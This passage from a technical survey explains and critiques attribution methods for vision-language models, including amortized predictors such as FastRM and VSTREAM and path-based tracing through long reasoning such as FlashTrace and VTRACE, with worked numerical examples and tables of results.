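- They used gradient checkpointing, which recomputes intermediate values during the backward pass instead of storing them all.
- They switched off the cache that speeds up text generation, which is of no use when the response is fixed.
- They limited the longer side of each picture to 336 pixels.

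The size limit should matter little for LLaVA-1.5, whose encoder takes images of 336 by 336 pixels anyway. The Qwen2.5-VL runs used FlashAttention where possible, which avoids storing the full attention matrices, and limited images to 448 pixels. Qwen2.5-VL uses more tokens for larger images, so some of the saving may come from giving the model less detail.

EAGLE's memory advantage over iGOS++ therefore depends heavily on the implementation. Forward-only methods still need less memory than gradient-based ones, but both can fit on one consumer graphics card. Running times in these tests were also close, with TRACE taking 22.3 seconds to find a mask on LLaVA-1.5 and iGOS++ taking 22.5 seconds to compute a map.

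### When the model is behind an interface

EAGLE, PhaseWin and TRACE need no gradients or attention weights, so in principle they work on commercial models available only through an API. AtMan has no backward pass either, but it can't be used on such models because it changes the attention scores inside the model.

The possible experiments depend on which probabilities the model's interface returns. If it returns the probability of every token in a response the user supplies, all three search methods work as described. Some interfaces return probabilities only for text the model has just generated. These interfaces can't score a fixed caption in one call, but they are enough for yes-or-no questions. The target can then be the probability of the answer's first word, as in TRACE's tests on POPE, because there are no earlier words to hold fixed. The interface must still list the target word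 among the alternatives, even when masking has made that word unlikely.

If the interface returns only text, the user has to estimate the probability by asking the same question repeatedly. When answers are sampled at random, the share of "yes" answers in 100 calls has a standard error of at most 0.05. At 100 calls per input, hiding each of 64 regions in turn would take 6,400 calls, TRACE's 160 masks 16,000, and EAGLE's full search 416,000.

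Captions need a different measure, because a model rarely writes the same sentence twice. *Interpreting vision and language generative models with semantic visual priors* compares captions through a numerical representation of their meaning. For the cat in the banana tree, "A kitten sits among some leaves" should count as a small change and "Green bananas hang from a tree" as a larger one. If the interface always returns the same caption for the same input, one caption per masked picture is enough, so ten regions need 1,024 calls for exact Shapley values and fewer with sampling. The resulting map explains the caption as a whole. To explain only the word "cat", a user can record whether each new caption still mentions a cat, much as Neo and colleagues counted how often LLaVA-1.5 left an object out of its description.

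## Training a small module to predict the explanation

A search method such as EAGLE takes minutes to explain a caption and must repeat the whole search for the next one. To avoid this repetition, developers take thousands of examples, run a slow method on each or measure the effects of removing parts of the input, and train a small module on the results. The module then estimates the attribution for a new example in a fraction of a second. Researchers call this amortized attribution, after the accounting practice of spreading a one-off cost over many uses.

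The module's speed is useful only if its estimates are faithful, which depends largely on whether it learned to predict another method's attribution maps or the measured effects of removing parts of the input.

### FastSHAP

*FastSHAP* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) traces the most direct approach to Schwab and Karlen (2019), who computed explanations with an existing method and trained a network to reproduce them. This takes a lot of computation for Shapley values, because each training label requires many runs of the model.

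FastSHAP needs no labels. At each training step, it picks a random input and a random set S of features to leave visible, runs the model once, and adjusts the network to reduce

[v(S) − v(∅) − Σ φᵢ]²,

where v(S) is the model's output with only S visible, v(∅) is its output with everything hidden, φᵢ is the network's estimate for feature i, and the sum runs over the features in S. Kernel SHAP minimizes the same squared error, but separately for each input. A single random set says very little about one input. Over many similar inputs, however, the errors average out. Jethani and colleagues prove that a flexible enough network with enough data ends up at the exact Shapley values, provided its estimates add up to the right total.

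FastSHAP adjusts the network's estimates so that they add up to the total change in probability. Suppose the network gives three regions 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, but uncovering the whole picture raises the probability by 0.9. The estimates fall short by 0.3, so FastSHAP adds 0.1 to each.

On tabular data with 12 to 96 features, such as census records, older estimators needed 200 to 2,000 model runs per input to match what FastSHAP achieved with one pass of its network.

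To deal with hidden features, Jethani and colleagues usually train a second network that predicts the original model's output from the visible features alone. This approximates averaging the original model's output over plausible values of the hidden features, but takes only one run. It also changes what the scores mean. If umbrellas nearly always appear with rain, the second network can use visible rain as evidence of a hidden umbrella, so the rain gets credit even if the original model doesn't use it.

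FastSHAP explains classifiers, which have a fixed list of possible outputs. In a vision-language model, the target of the explanation is a word in a particular sentence, and the same word can depend on different parts of the picture in different sentences. A predictor for such a model therefore needs information about the target as well as the picture. FastRM and VSTREAM take this information from values the model already computed while generating the target.

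### FastRM: copying relevance maps

Ben-Melech Stan and colleagues trained FastRM to reproduce the relevance maps of Chefer, Gur and Wolf, which combine attention with gradients, for the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaVA-1.5. They released it in December 2024 and revised it in 2025. Ben-Melech Stan and colleagues also presented it at a workshop on uncertainty and hallucination, with an added measure of the model's confidence based on the entropy of a map. They built the module as follows:

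1. Ask the model 10,000 questions from VQA, a dataset of questions about photographs, and compute a relevance map for every token of each answer. At about ten tokens per answer, this gives 100,000 training samples.
2. Keep the scores of the 576 image patches and turn them into labels. A patch gets a 1 if its score is at least 0.3 times the highest score in the map, and a 0 otherwise.
3. Save the hidden states of all tokens after the model's last layer.
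4. Train the module to predict the labels from these hidden states.

The module is a single layer that resembles one attention head. After normalizing the hidden states, it uses one matrix, W_Q, to turn the target position's hidden state into a query and another, W_K, to turn each patch's hidden state into a key. The estimate for patch i is

pᵢ = σ( (W_Q h_t) · (W_K hᵢ) / √d ),

where h_t is the hidden state at the target position, hᵢ is the hidden state of patch i, d is the length of the query and key vectors, and σ is the sigmoid function, which converts any number into one between 0 and 1. If both matrices are square, the version for the smaller model has about 34 million weights, or 0.5% of the model it explains.

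Ben-Melech Stan and colleagues chose yes-or-no labels because more than 90% of the patches had relevance scores below 5% of the highest score, and they regarded most of these low scores as background noise. FastRM therefore estimates how likely a patch is to pass the threshold. A patch at 31% of the highest score gets the same training label as the highest-scoring patch, so the brightness of a FastRM map doesn't show how relevant a patch is.

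FastRM is also limited by its input. Like TAM, it uses the image tokens' final hidden states, which contain no direct record of what the model relied on. It therefore works only to the extent that patches with high relevance scores have recognizable final hidden states. Ben-Melech Stan and colleagues suggest adding hidden states from earlier layers in future versions.

### Why 98% accuracy can go with an F1 of 0.57

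The table compares FastRM's predictions with the labels from relevance maps. FastRM didn't train on GQA or POPE, which are two other sets of questions about photographs.

| Dataset | 7B, accuracy | 7B, F1 | 13B, accuracy | 13B, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA | 0.981 | 0.57 | 0.993 | 0.72 |
| GQA | 0.999 | 0.66 | 0.996 | 0.81 |
| POPE | 0.990 | 0.63 | 0.998 | 0.84 |

Accuracy is the share of patches that FastRM classifies correctly, and it is high mainly because nearly all patches are irrelevant. Suppose 12 of the 576 patches are relevant, and the module marks 8 of them as relevant along with 8 irrelevant ones. It misclassifies 12 patches (4 missed and 8 wrongly marked), so its accuracy is 97.9%. A module that marked no patches as relevant would also misclassify 12 and have the same accuracy.

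F1 ignores the patches that are correctly left unmarked:

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses).

In the example, the F1 is 16 / (16 + 8 + 4) ≈ 0.57. The module that marks nothing gets 0, and one that marks 16 patches at random gets about 0.02 on average. An F1 of 0.57 is therefore far better than chance, but about half the highlighted patches may be ones that the relevance map would have left out.

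Ben-Melech Stan and colleagues take the higher scores on GQA and POPE as a sign that FastRM generalizes well, but accuracy on GQA is high partly because the labels are much sparser than on VQA. An accuracy of 99.9% means less than one wrong patch per map, so an F1 of 0.66 is possible only if the GQA labels mark one or two patches per map on average. The same calculation gives between 7 and 18 for VQA. The threshold may explain the difference. If a map has a single extremely bright patch, every other patch falls below 30% of it and gets a 0. Relevance maps sometimes contain stray bright patches unrelated to any object, and reproducing them raises FastRM's F1.

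### How much time FastRM saves

On 1,000 VQA questions with answers of up to 100 tokens, FastRM was on average 620 times as fast as computing the relevance maps directly, and it reduced memory use by 44%. The average speedup depends heavily on answer length. For a 100-token answer, FastRM took 0.35 seconds instead of 14 minutes, making it 2,400 times as fast.

Ben-Melech Stan and colleagues describe the growth in the original method's running time as exponential. The two times they give, about 15 seconds for 10 tokens and 14 minutes for 100, can't establish this, because other curves pass through the same two points. In an exponential curve, each extra token multiplies the time by a constant, here about 1.046. In a power law, the time grows with a fixed power of the number of tokens, here about 1.75. The two curves differ everywhere else:

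| Tokens in the answer | Exponential | Power law |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 seconds | 15 seconds |
| 50 | 1.5 minutes | 4.2 minutes |
| 100 | 14 minutes | 14 minutes |
| 200 | 20 hours | 47 minutes |

There is no apparent reason for the method's running time to grow exponentially, because the image and the prompt already make up most of the sequence. Even if the work per token grew with the cube of the sequence length, a 100-token answer would take only about 12 times as long as a 10-token one, but the measured increase is 56 times. A better implementation would therefore probably reduce FastRM's advantage. At a steady 1.5 seconds per token, a 100-token answer would take 150 seconds, and FastRM would be about 430 times as fast.

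That would still be a large saving. The saving is largest for long answers, but FastRM was trained on short ones. Its published accuracy results cover only question answering, so it is unknown how well FastRM reproduces the maps for long captions.

### What a copy inherits

Ben-Melech Stan and colleagues also ran masking tests, because agreement with relevance maps isn't evidence of faithfulness. They hid image patches for 10,000 VQA questions and counted how often the model still gave an answer that at least three human annotators had given. When they started with the patches FastRM ranked highest, accuracy fell faster than with Grad-CAM or a random order, but slightly more slowly than with the original relevance maps. When they started with the lowest-ranked patches, accuracy held up almost as well as with the original maps. Results on GQA and POPE were similar.

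These results are better than one might expect from an F1 of 0.57. Many of the patches on which FastRM and the labels disagree probably matter little to the answer. However, the tests are less sensitive than fixed-response scoring because they let the model answer again and check only whether the new answer is correct. They miss any drop in an answer's probability that doesn't change the answer, and they can't show a fall in accuracy on questions the model already got wrong.

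Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learn to Rank*, a study of image classifiers, that a predictor trained on another method's maps may adopt that method's biases. Random errors in the maps are less of a problem because they tend to average out over thousands of training examples, much as they do in FastSHAP, but systematic errors don't. For example, if relevance maps often highlighted the top-left patch regardless of the picture, FastRM would learn to highlight it too, and its F1 would go up. A module trained on measured effects would learn that hiding this patch changes nothing.

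### AT2: one weight per attention head

Raw attention is an unreliable explanation, perhaps partly because averaging gives every attention head the same weight. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) shows how much heads can differ in a text-only model. The researchers asked Phi-3.5-mini for the length of a kicker's shortest field goal in a football report. One head in layer 19 attended strongly to the three distances the model mentioned in its answer, while two other heads attended mostly to unrelated parts of the report.

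Their method, AT2, learns how far to rely on each head. It hides random parts of the input, measures how the probability of the original response changes, and fits one weight per head to predict those changes. The weights then apply to any new text. The score of part i is

Σ θ · aᵢ,

where aᵢ is a head's attention to that part, averaged over the tokens of the response, θ is the head's learned weight, and the sum runs over all heads in all layers.

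The following example has two heads and three regions of a picture. During training, hiding whatever head 1 attended to usually made the response much less likely, while hiding whatever head 2 attended to made little difference. Head 1 therefore has a weight of 2, and head 2 has a weight of 0.1.

| | Cat | Leaves | Sky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1, attention | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Head 2, attention | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
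| Plain average | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| Weighted sum | 0.61 | 0.21 | 0.26 |

The plain average ranks the sky first, while the weighted sum ranks the cat first. Cohen-Wang and colleagues report that AT2 performed about as well as methods that hide parts of the input again for each example, and was several times more efficient. When they used AT2 to remove the less important parts of a long context, the model's answers to questions from HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset, improved.

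### VSTREAM: predicting removal effects in pictures

VSTREAM, which Kang and colleagues released in April 2026, applies the same idea to vision-language models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Training has four steps:

1. Divide each picture into regions that roughly match objects, blocks of text or parts of a diagram. VSTREAM does this by merging patches with similar features, which it gets from a separate vision model, DINOv3.
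2. Choose a target, such as one step of the reasoning. For each region, record every head's average attention from the target's tokens to the region's tokens. A model with 32 layers of 36 heads gives 1,152 numbers per region.
3. Hide 32 random sets of regions by blocking attention to them, and measure how far the log-probability of the target falls each time.
4. Adjust one weight per head so that the predicted and measured effects correlate as closely as possible.

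Once trained on about 2,000 examples, VSTREAM needs no extra runs of the model it explains. It multiplies the recorded attention by the weights, and can do this for one step of the reasoning while the model writes the next. The table gives averages over five types of task on Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) measures how well a method predicts the effects of hiding several regions together. Random scores get an LDS of 0.31.

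| Method | LDS | Drop after hiding the top five regions | Seconds per 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.020 |
| Input gradients | 0.64 | 0.76 | 2.80 |
| TAM | 0.69 | 0.99 | 1.90 |
| AttnLRP | 0.71 | 0.89 | 2.60 |
| VSTREAM | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.024 |

VSTREAM takes about as long as raw attention and is as faithful as AttnLRP, which takes 108 times as long. Its lead of 0.01 in LDS is too small to matter, and on the three other models that Kang and colleagues tested, it was 0.01 ahead, level and 0.01 behind. VSTREAM also has an advantage because it is trained on the kind of effect that LDS measures. The TAM row may be for a different method from the one Li and colleagues published, which uses the image tokens' final hidden states. Kang and colleagues' appendix describes TAM as attention multiplied by the size of the value vectors.

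A larger predictor hardly helped. With one weight per attention head, VSTREAM explained 65% of the variance in the measured effects, while a small neural network with 256 times as many parameters explained 67%. Most of the remaining error therefore probably comes from information that attention weights don't capture, or from the assumption that the effects of regions add up, which fails when two regions duplicate each other.

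Several design choices affect how to read a VSTREAM map:

- The training objective rewards correlation, which doesn't depend on scale. A score of 0.6 therefore isn't a predicted fall of 0.6 in log-probability, and only comparisons between regions for the same target have a clear meaning.
- The weights produce one score per region. To get a finer map, VSTREAM spreads each score over the region's patches according to DINOv3's own attention. Detail within a region therefore reflects what DINOv3 finds salient, and may have nothing to do with the model being explained.
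- The quality of the regions limits the quality of the map. DINOv3 may not separate small print or very small objects from their surroundings.
- VSTREAM trained only on examples that the model answered correctly. Kang and colleagues warn that its scores may be less reliable when the reasoning is wrong, which is often when people most want an explanation. Its predictions did become less accurate in incorrect reasoning, from about a fifth of the way through.

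A module trained on measured effects does not depend on another attribution method, but it still depends on how the developers removed the regions. Blocking attention in the language model can understate a region's importance, and VSTREAM then learns the understated value.

### New tasks and new models

A predictor's weights may suit only the kind of picture it trained on. Kang and colleagues tested this by training VSTREAM on one type of task at a time. On Qwen3-VL, LDS was 0.70–0.74 on the type it trained on and 0.53–0.65 on the others. They describe most of the scores on other types as 75–90% of the original performance, but random scores already get about 0.3, and VSTREAM kept 54–84% of its advantage over that baseline. For example, the weights trained on mathematical diagrams scored 0.54 on scanned documents, which is better than raw attention (0.42) but much worse than AttnLRP (0.73),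 which needs no training.

Training on a mix of all five task types solved most of this problem, and one set of weights then did well on each type. VSTREAM weights trained on natural images also worked on medical scans from the VQA-RAD dataset without retraining. Their LDS on the scans was 0.67, compared with 0.66 for AttnLRP and 0.41 for raw attention. Medical scans look very different from everyday photographs, so visual similarity alone can't explain when the weights transfer.

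Moving to a new model is harder because VSTREAM and FastRM both need retraining for each one. VSTREAM's weights apply to particular attention heads, and a head with the same number in another model may do something different. FastRM's matrices depend on how a particular model represents words and patches.

Schinagl and colleagues trained AHA to predict explanations for image classifiers. They trained it to maximize the gap between insertion and deletion areas directly, using a smoothed version of sorting so that gradients could pass through the ranking. AHA takes the picture and the class to explain, but no internal values from the classifier, so it can be run unchanged on a second classifier. When they moved it from one vision transformer to another with smaller patches, the gap was 0.650, compared with 0.715 for a version trained on the second one.

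AHA can also adjust its map to a single picture by taking a few gradient steps on the insertion and deletion scores. Three steps raised the transferred version's gap to 0.739, which is higher than the version trained for that classifier achieved without these steps. They also increased the running time from 0.016 to 0.547 seconds.

The transfer test used only pictures that the classifiers got right, where different classifiers probably rely on similar evidence. Another experiment shows that transfer can fail. Schinagl and colleagues retrained a classifier after adding a small white circle to every training picture of sunglasses. The classifier learned the shortcut and recognized every test picture of sunglasses that had the circle. In the example they show, the version of AHA trained on the original classifier still highlighted ordinary features of sunglasses. The map shifted to the circle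 only after several gradient steps using the retrained classifier.

Without those steps, AHA could not detect the change because its input contained no information about the new classifier. FastRM and VSTREAM take internal values from the model, so their maps can change when the model does, but their old weights may no longer convert those values into correct maps. A fine-tuned model usually keeps the same layers and heads, so an outdated module will run without an error and may still produce plausible maps.

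The safest check is to measure some real removal effects on the updated model and recompute the LDS. With 50 examples and 32 random masks each, this takes 1,600 forward passes, or about seven minutes at the speed implied by VSTREAM's training time. A clear fall in the score means the module needs retraining.

### When training pays off

The break-even point is the number of explanations after which a trained predictor has saved as much time as its training took:

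N = T / (t_slow − t_fast),

where T is the one-off cost, including the cost of making the training data, and the other two terms are the times per explanation for the slow method and the predictor.

Schinagl and colleagues calculated this for AHA, which took about 4.5 hours (16,200 seconds) to train and needs 0.016 seconds per map. MDA, which optimizes the ranking separately for each picture, needs 13.645 seconds. Dividing AHA's training time by the time it saves per map gives about 1,190 maps. The table also includes rough estimates for FastRM and VSTREAM, based on their published running times.

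| Predictor and alternative | One-off cost | Time saved each time | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| AHA instead of MDA | 4.5 hours | 13.6 seconds per map | 1,190 maps |
| AHA instead of TIS, which removes sets of patches | 4.5 hours | 1.15 seconds per map | 14,070 maps |
| FastRM instead of relevance maps, 10-token answers | 42 hours | 15 seconds per answer | 10,000 answers |
| FastRM instead of relevance maps, 100-token answers | 42 hours | 14 minutes per answer | 180 answers |
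| VSTREAM instead of AttnLRP, 2,000 tokens of reasoning | 4.5 hours | 8.6 minutes per response | 31 responses |

Computing the relevance maps for FastRM's 10,000 training answers takes 42 hours, at 15 seconds per answer, and training the module takes additional time. Any predictor that copies a slower method needs this first step, because its training targets come from running that method on the whole training set. If new answers are as short as the training answers, the predictor must explain at least as many answers as it was trained on before it saves time overall. Longer answers lower that number because each one saves more time.

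VSTREAM's one-off computing time is less certain. Kang and colleagues report a total of about 4.5 hours on one graphics processor for 2,000 examples, which require 64,000 masked runs. Elsewhere, they estimate two to four hours for 16,000 runs, and at that rate 64,000 would take 8 to 16 hours. Even if it took 16 hours, VSTREAM would save that much time after about 110 long responses. A smaller training set would also reduce the one-off time. With 1,000 examples, VSTREAM reached 95% of the performance it had with 10,000, and with 500 it reached 82%.

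The 4.5 hours listed in the table for training AHA are on four graphics processors running in parallel, which makes 18 processor-hours. Counting each processor's time separately multiplies the break-even points by four, to about 4,800 maps for MDA and 56,000 for TIS. However, Schinagl and colleagues could reduce the training time to about two hours with only a small loss of quality by testing eight stages of each deletion and insertion curve instead of 16.

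VSTREAM never saves time over raw attention, which is slightly faster and needs no training, so the only reason to prefer VSTREAM is that its maps are more faithful. For someone who has to explain a few dozen captions, running a slow method directly is simpler and avoids the predictor's errors. A live display needs a fast method even for a few maps, because a user can't wait several minutes for each one.

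If a company updates its model every month and has to retrain the predictor each time, it needs to reach the break-even point again before the next update.

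## Tracing image and text evidence through long reasoning

Suppose someone shows a vision-language model the photograph of the cat in the banana tree and asks whether the fruit is ripe. The model writes, "The bananas are green. Green bananas are unripe, so the answer is no." Because the earlier words almost determine the final "no", an attribution map for "no" may give nearly all the credit to "green" and "unripe" and hardly any to the fruit in the image, even if the model needed the image to write "green".

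Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, measured this effect in a text-only model, Qwen3-8B, which had to find facts scattered through a long document. They used AttnLRP to explain the final answers. As the written reasoning got longer, its share of the attribution rose from about 80% to over 90%. They also ranked the input tokens alone. The top 10% contained 26% of the relevant tokens when the model answered directly, but less than 10% when it reasoned first.

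The problem can be worse with images. When Yuan and colleagues counted only the direct links between tokens in Qwen3-VL-8B, the image received 0.7% of the answer's attribution. Image and text scores also may not be comparable. In one of their examples, the model correctly counts two dogs, but two existing methods rank no image patch among their top ten tokens. Option letters, punctuation and words from the question take up much of the top ten.

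### Did the word depend on the image at all?

The simplest check is to mask the whole image, keep the response fixed and see how much each token's probability changes. Chen and colleagues use this check to pick out sensitive tokens, with a threshold of 0.2. They describe the threshold in logits, but their formulas use probabilities. If the threshold applies to probabilities, a token whose probability fell from 0.15 to zero would not count as sensitive.

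They don't trust this check to measure how much a word relies on the image, because a word's probability can rise and then fall as more of the picture becomes visible. Suppose "bananas" has a probability of 0.6 with a blank picture, since the caption already mentions a banana tree. The probability rises to 0.9 when only the fruit is visible, then falls back to 0.6 as the rest of the scene makes other words more likely. Comparing the full picture with the blank one would suggest the image had no effect.

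Their influence score uses EAGLE's whole insertion curve:

I = Σᵣ [p(r) − min p],

where p(r) is the word's probability with the top r regions visible, and min p is the lowest value that p(r) reaches. If the probabilities for "bananas" with one to four regions are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, the influence score is 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1 + 0 = 0.6. A word that ignores the image has a flat curve and a score of 0.

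A token's curve can also be flat when the token depends strongly on the image, because the sum and the minimum both start with one region visible and leave out the blank picture. If "cat" has a probability of 0.1 with a blank picture, rises to 0.9 when the top region appears, and stays at 0.9 as more regions are added, its influence score is 0. Including the blank picture in the minimum would fix this.

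The main formula adds up p(r) minus the lowest probability, but the algorithm in the paper's supplement adds up the highest probability minus p(r), so anyone using the score should also check which version the code computes. With 64 regions, a word that has a probability of 0.1 after one region and 0.9 from the second onwards scores 50.4 with the main formula and 0.8 with the supplement's. For a word that reaches 0.9 only when the last region appears, the two scores are swapped.

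MM-SHAP, which Parcalabescu and Frank introduced in 2022, compares the image with the text. It estimates a Shapley value φ for every image region and every text token, and defines the image's share as

Σ |φᵢ| over the image / Σ |φᵢ| over the image and the text.

Because MM-SHAP sums absolute values, it measures how much the model used each source, whether or not that source helped. Suppose one image region raises the probability of a word by 0.3, another lowers it by 0.3, and the text tokens' absolute values add up to 0.6. If the effects are additive, masking the whole image changes nothing, but the image's MM-SHAP share is 50%. The disadvantage is that estimation errors can't cancel out, so a hundred irrelevant patches with small random errors add up to a visible share. Shares are therefore comparable only between runs with similar regions and sample sizes.

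None of these measures would recover the fruit's role in the answer "no", because they all hold the words "green" and "unripe" fixed.

### Following information from token to token

Ferrando and Voita developed a method for tracing such connections inside text models in *Information Flow Routes* (2024), usually shortened to IFR. Within a layer, a token's new hidden state y is a sum. It includes the old hidden state, whatever each attention head added from each earlier token, and the output of the layer's feed-forward network. IFR scores each part z of the sum by how much smaller the total would be without it:

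max(0, ‖y‖ − ‖y − z‖),

where ‖y‖ is the sum of the absolute values of the vector's entries. If y = (3, 1) is the sum of (2, 1), (2, 0) and (−1, 0), its size is 4. Taking away the first part leaves a vector of size 1, so that part scores 3. The second part scores 2. Taking away the third makes the vector larger, so it scores 0.

IFR needs only one input, while path patching, an older technique, copies internal values between two nearly identical inputs that someone has to write. But IFR tends to find larger and less specific sets of components than path patching, according to *The Same But Different* (2024), a study of multilingual language models.

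Long responses are a problem for IFR because it explains one token at a time. FlashTrace, the method of Pan and colleagues, explains a whole span at once. It adds up the hidden states of all the target tokens and scores each source by its contribution to the total. This saves a lot of work because the content that a head takes from source token j is the same vector vⱼ for every target token, and only the attention weight differs:

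Σᵢ αᵢⱼ vⱼ = vⱼ Σᵢ αᵢⱼ.

The method can therefore add up the attention weights first and multiply once. For a span of 5,000 tokens, FlashTrace took less than 20 seconds and IFR more than 38 minutes. But adding first can lose information. If a source pushes two target tokens in opposite directions, its contributions cancel, even though each would have a positive score on its own.

To trace credit through the reasoning to the input, FlashTrace repeats the calculation. It first explains the answer, then explains the reasoning tokens, weighting each by its score from the first pass. Suppose the first pass gives 10% of the credit to the input and 90% to the reasoning, and the second pass traces 30% of the reasoning's credit to the input. The input's total is then 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.30 = 37%. The remaining 63% is still on reasoning tokens, and FlashTrace discards it unless it makes another pass. Pan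 and colleagues found one repetition sufficient and used it in their main experiments.

On MoreHopQA, a set of questions that require several steps of reasoning, FlashTrace took 0.72 seconds, while an exhaustive version that traces every reasoning token separately took 11.2 seconds. FlashTrace was slightly less faithful, with a deletion area of 0.128 compared with 0.116 for the exhaustive version (lower is better).

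FlashTrace's advantage in finding the relevant input is less certain. Pan and colleagues report that on one task, following variable assignments through a long text, the 10% of tokens it ranked highest included 70% of the relevant ones, compared with 14% for IFR. *DeltaTrace* repeated the comparison on the same 100 examples, using only the answer as the target and ranking only tokens from the body of the passage. FlashTrace found 72% of the relevant tokens, but IFR found 81%. Most of FlashTrace's original lead therefore seems to come from the choice of target or of which tokens to rank.

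### Keeping only the routes that reach the answer

Many links in a long response lead nowhere. A model may spend a paragraph on an idea and then abandon it. FlowTracer, which Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Reasoning Flow?*, developed to decide which tokens to reward during training, removes these dead ends. It averages attention weights over heads and layers to get a weight Wᵢₖ for the link from each token i to each later token k. Working backwards from the answer, it then computes how much of each token's influence gets there:

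h(i) = Σₖ Wᵢₖ h(k),

with h = 1 for the answer itself. Finally, it replaces each weight with Wᵢₖ h(k) / h(i), so that the weights leaving a token add up to 1.

Suppose "green" has a link of 0.3 to "unripe" and a link of 0.6 to a remark about the cat. "Unripe" has h = 0.5, and the remark has h = 0 because it never affects the answer. Then h for "green" is 0.15, and the new weights are 1 for "unripe" and 0 for the remark. The original weights would have sent two-thirds of the flow to the remark.

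FlowTracer is a reasonable way to find important steps in the reasoning, but a poor way to decide which image patch mattered most. It starts with the same amount of flow at every token of the question, so input tokens differ only in the flow they receive from other input tokens.

### How VTRACE adds up every path

Yuan and colleagues designed VTRACE, released in September 2026, for responses that depend on both pictures and text. It starts with a table W that scores the direct link from every token to every later one. For source i and receiver j, the score in one layer is

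[Σ α · (f̃ᵢ · Δⱼ)]₊ / ‖Δⱼ‖,

where the sum runs over attention heads, α is the attention weight, Δⱼ is everything that attention adds to the receiver in that layer, and f̃ᵢ is the source's content, adjusted as described below. The dot product is large when the source's content points in the same direction as the total update. The plus sign means that negative results become 0, and ‖Δⱼ‖ is now the ordinary length of the vector. VTRACE averages the scores over all layers.

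The adjustment subtracts the average content of the source's modality. All image patches share some content because they are image patches, and the same is true of words in the prompt. If three patches would contribute 5, 5 and 8 to an update, subtracting the average of 6 leaves −1, −1 and 2, so only the distinctive third patch keeps a positive score. The subtraction could hide evidence that is spread evenly over the picture, such as the colour of a clear sky.

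Next, VTRACE divides every score by the largest one in the table and adds up the contributions of all paths from one token to another. The strength of a path is the product of its links. Take three tokens from the example, with weights that are already scaled:

| Link | Weight |
|---|---|
| Fruit patch to "green" | 0.8 |
| "green" to "unripe" | 0.5 |
| Fruit patch to "unripe" | 0.1 |

The total from the fruit to "unripe" is 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.5. Four-fifths of this comes from the indirect path, which a table of direct links would omit.

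A response with hundreds of tokens has far too many paths to list, but matrix algebra gives the sum exactly. If Ŵ is the scaled table, Ŵ² contains the totals for all two-link paths, Ŵ³ those for three links, and so on. Links only run forwards, so no path can loop and the series ends. The sum is

R = γŴ + γ²Ŵ² + γ³Ŵ³ + … = (I − γŴ)⁻¹ − I,

where I is the identity matrix and γ is a discount for longer paths. Yuan and colleagues use γ = 1, which means no discount. With γ = 0.5, the total in the example would be 0.05 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.15.

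In Qwen3-VL-8B, the image's share of the answer's attribution was 0.7% with direct links alone. Adding indirect paths raised it to 1.6% with paths of up to two links, 6.2% with up to eight and 8.5% with all of them. Indirect paths can also greatly change how patches rank. In one picture, a police officer's cap influenced the answer through words such as "wearing" and "badge". The patch with the cap ranked 164th of 176 by direct links, 51st by the single strongest path and 2nd by the sum of all paths.

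The totals have no upper limit, so they can't be read as shares. If a source, a target and the 10 tokens between them were all connected by links of 0.1, the total from source to target would be 0.1 × 1.1¹⁰ ≈ 0.26. With 100 tokens between them, it would be about 1,378. Most real links are much weaker, but the ranking of the scores is still more informative than their size.

Dividing by the largest score also means that a single outlier can shift credit from indirect evidence to direct evidence. If one unusually strong link doubles the maximum, every other link is halved, so two-link paths fall to a quarter and longer ones fall further, just as they would if γ were set to 0.5. This may be why no single value of γ suits every method. When Yuan and colleagues added path sums to IFR, the best value was around 0.5.

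The final step of the path calculation gives each token r one score:

uᵣ = (1 + In) × Out,

where In is the total from all earlier tokens to r, and Out is the total from r to the target. A token therefore gets credit for paths that pass through it as well as for those that start there. In the example, the fruit patch scores (1 + 0) × 0.5 = 0.5 and "green" scores (1 + 0.8) × 0.5 = 0.9. The formula may favour input tokens that come late in the sequence, since more tokens can feed into them. Running VTRACE on pictures of pure noise, as Trędowicz and colleagues did with methods for video, would show how large this bias is.

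### Putting image and text on one scale

In these experiments, the question comes after the image, so its words can accumulate attribution from the image patches and score higher. VTRACE corrects this imbalance by measuring how much the response depends on the image and on the text. It replaces the image, the text, or both with the model's padding token and records how much the log-probability of the fixed response falls each time.

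Suppose the log-probability falls by 2 without the image, by 5 without the text and by 6 without both. The separate losses add up to 7, which is 1 more than the joint loss, so the two sources partly duplicate each other. Shapley values for two players divide this overlap equally:

- Image: (2 + 6 − 5) / 2 = 1.5
- Text: (5 + 6 − 2) / 2 = 4.5

The image's share is 1.5 / 6 = 25%. VTRACE then multiplies all image scores by the same factor so that they make up 25% of the total. If the text scores add up to 30 and the image scores to 2, the factor is 5, since 10 is 25% of 40. This doesn't change the ranking of the image patches.

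This takes only three extra forward passes, far fewer than MM-SHAP, which computes a value for every region and word. But the formula measures the losses on the whole response even when the target is a single word. The same 25% would apply to the maps for "green", a word that probably depends heavily on the picture, and "so", which doesn't.

VTRACE does not calibrate the scores if the estimated contribution of the image or the text is zero or negative, which could happen when a misleading picture makes the response less likely. A reader who sees very few patches near the top of a joint ranking should check whether VTRACE calibrated the scores.

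### How faithful the rankings are

Yuan and colleagues compared VTRACE with seven other methods on six sets of visual reasoning questions, including mathematics problems, logic puzzles and college exams. Qwen3-VL-8B wrote one response of up to 2,048 tokens to each question, and every method explained that response. To test the explanations, the researchers measured the probability of the full response while blurring parts of the picture and, in the joint setting, also replacing words in the question with padding.

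The table shows results averaged over the six benchmarks. HETA uses second derivatives as well as gradients, and ReAGent repeatedly replaces tokens and records how the output changes.

| Method | Image only, insertion | Image only, deletion | Joint, insertion | Joint, deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAGent | 0.509 | 0.454 | 0.375 | 0.331 |
| HETA | 0.524 | 0.449 | 0.514 | 0.269 |
| FlowTracer | 0.563 | 0.397 | 0.526 | 0.253 |
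| Attention rollout | 0.584 | 0.414 | 0.533 | 0.290 |
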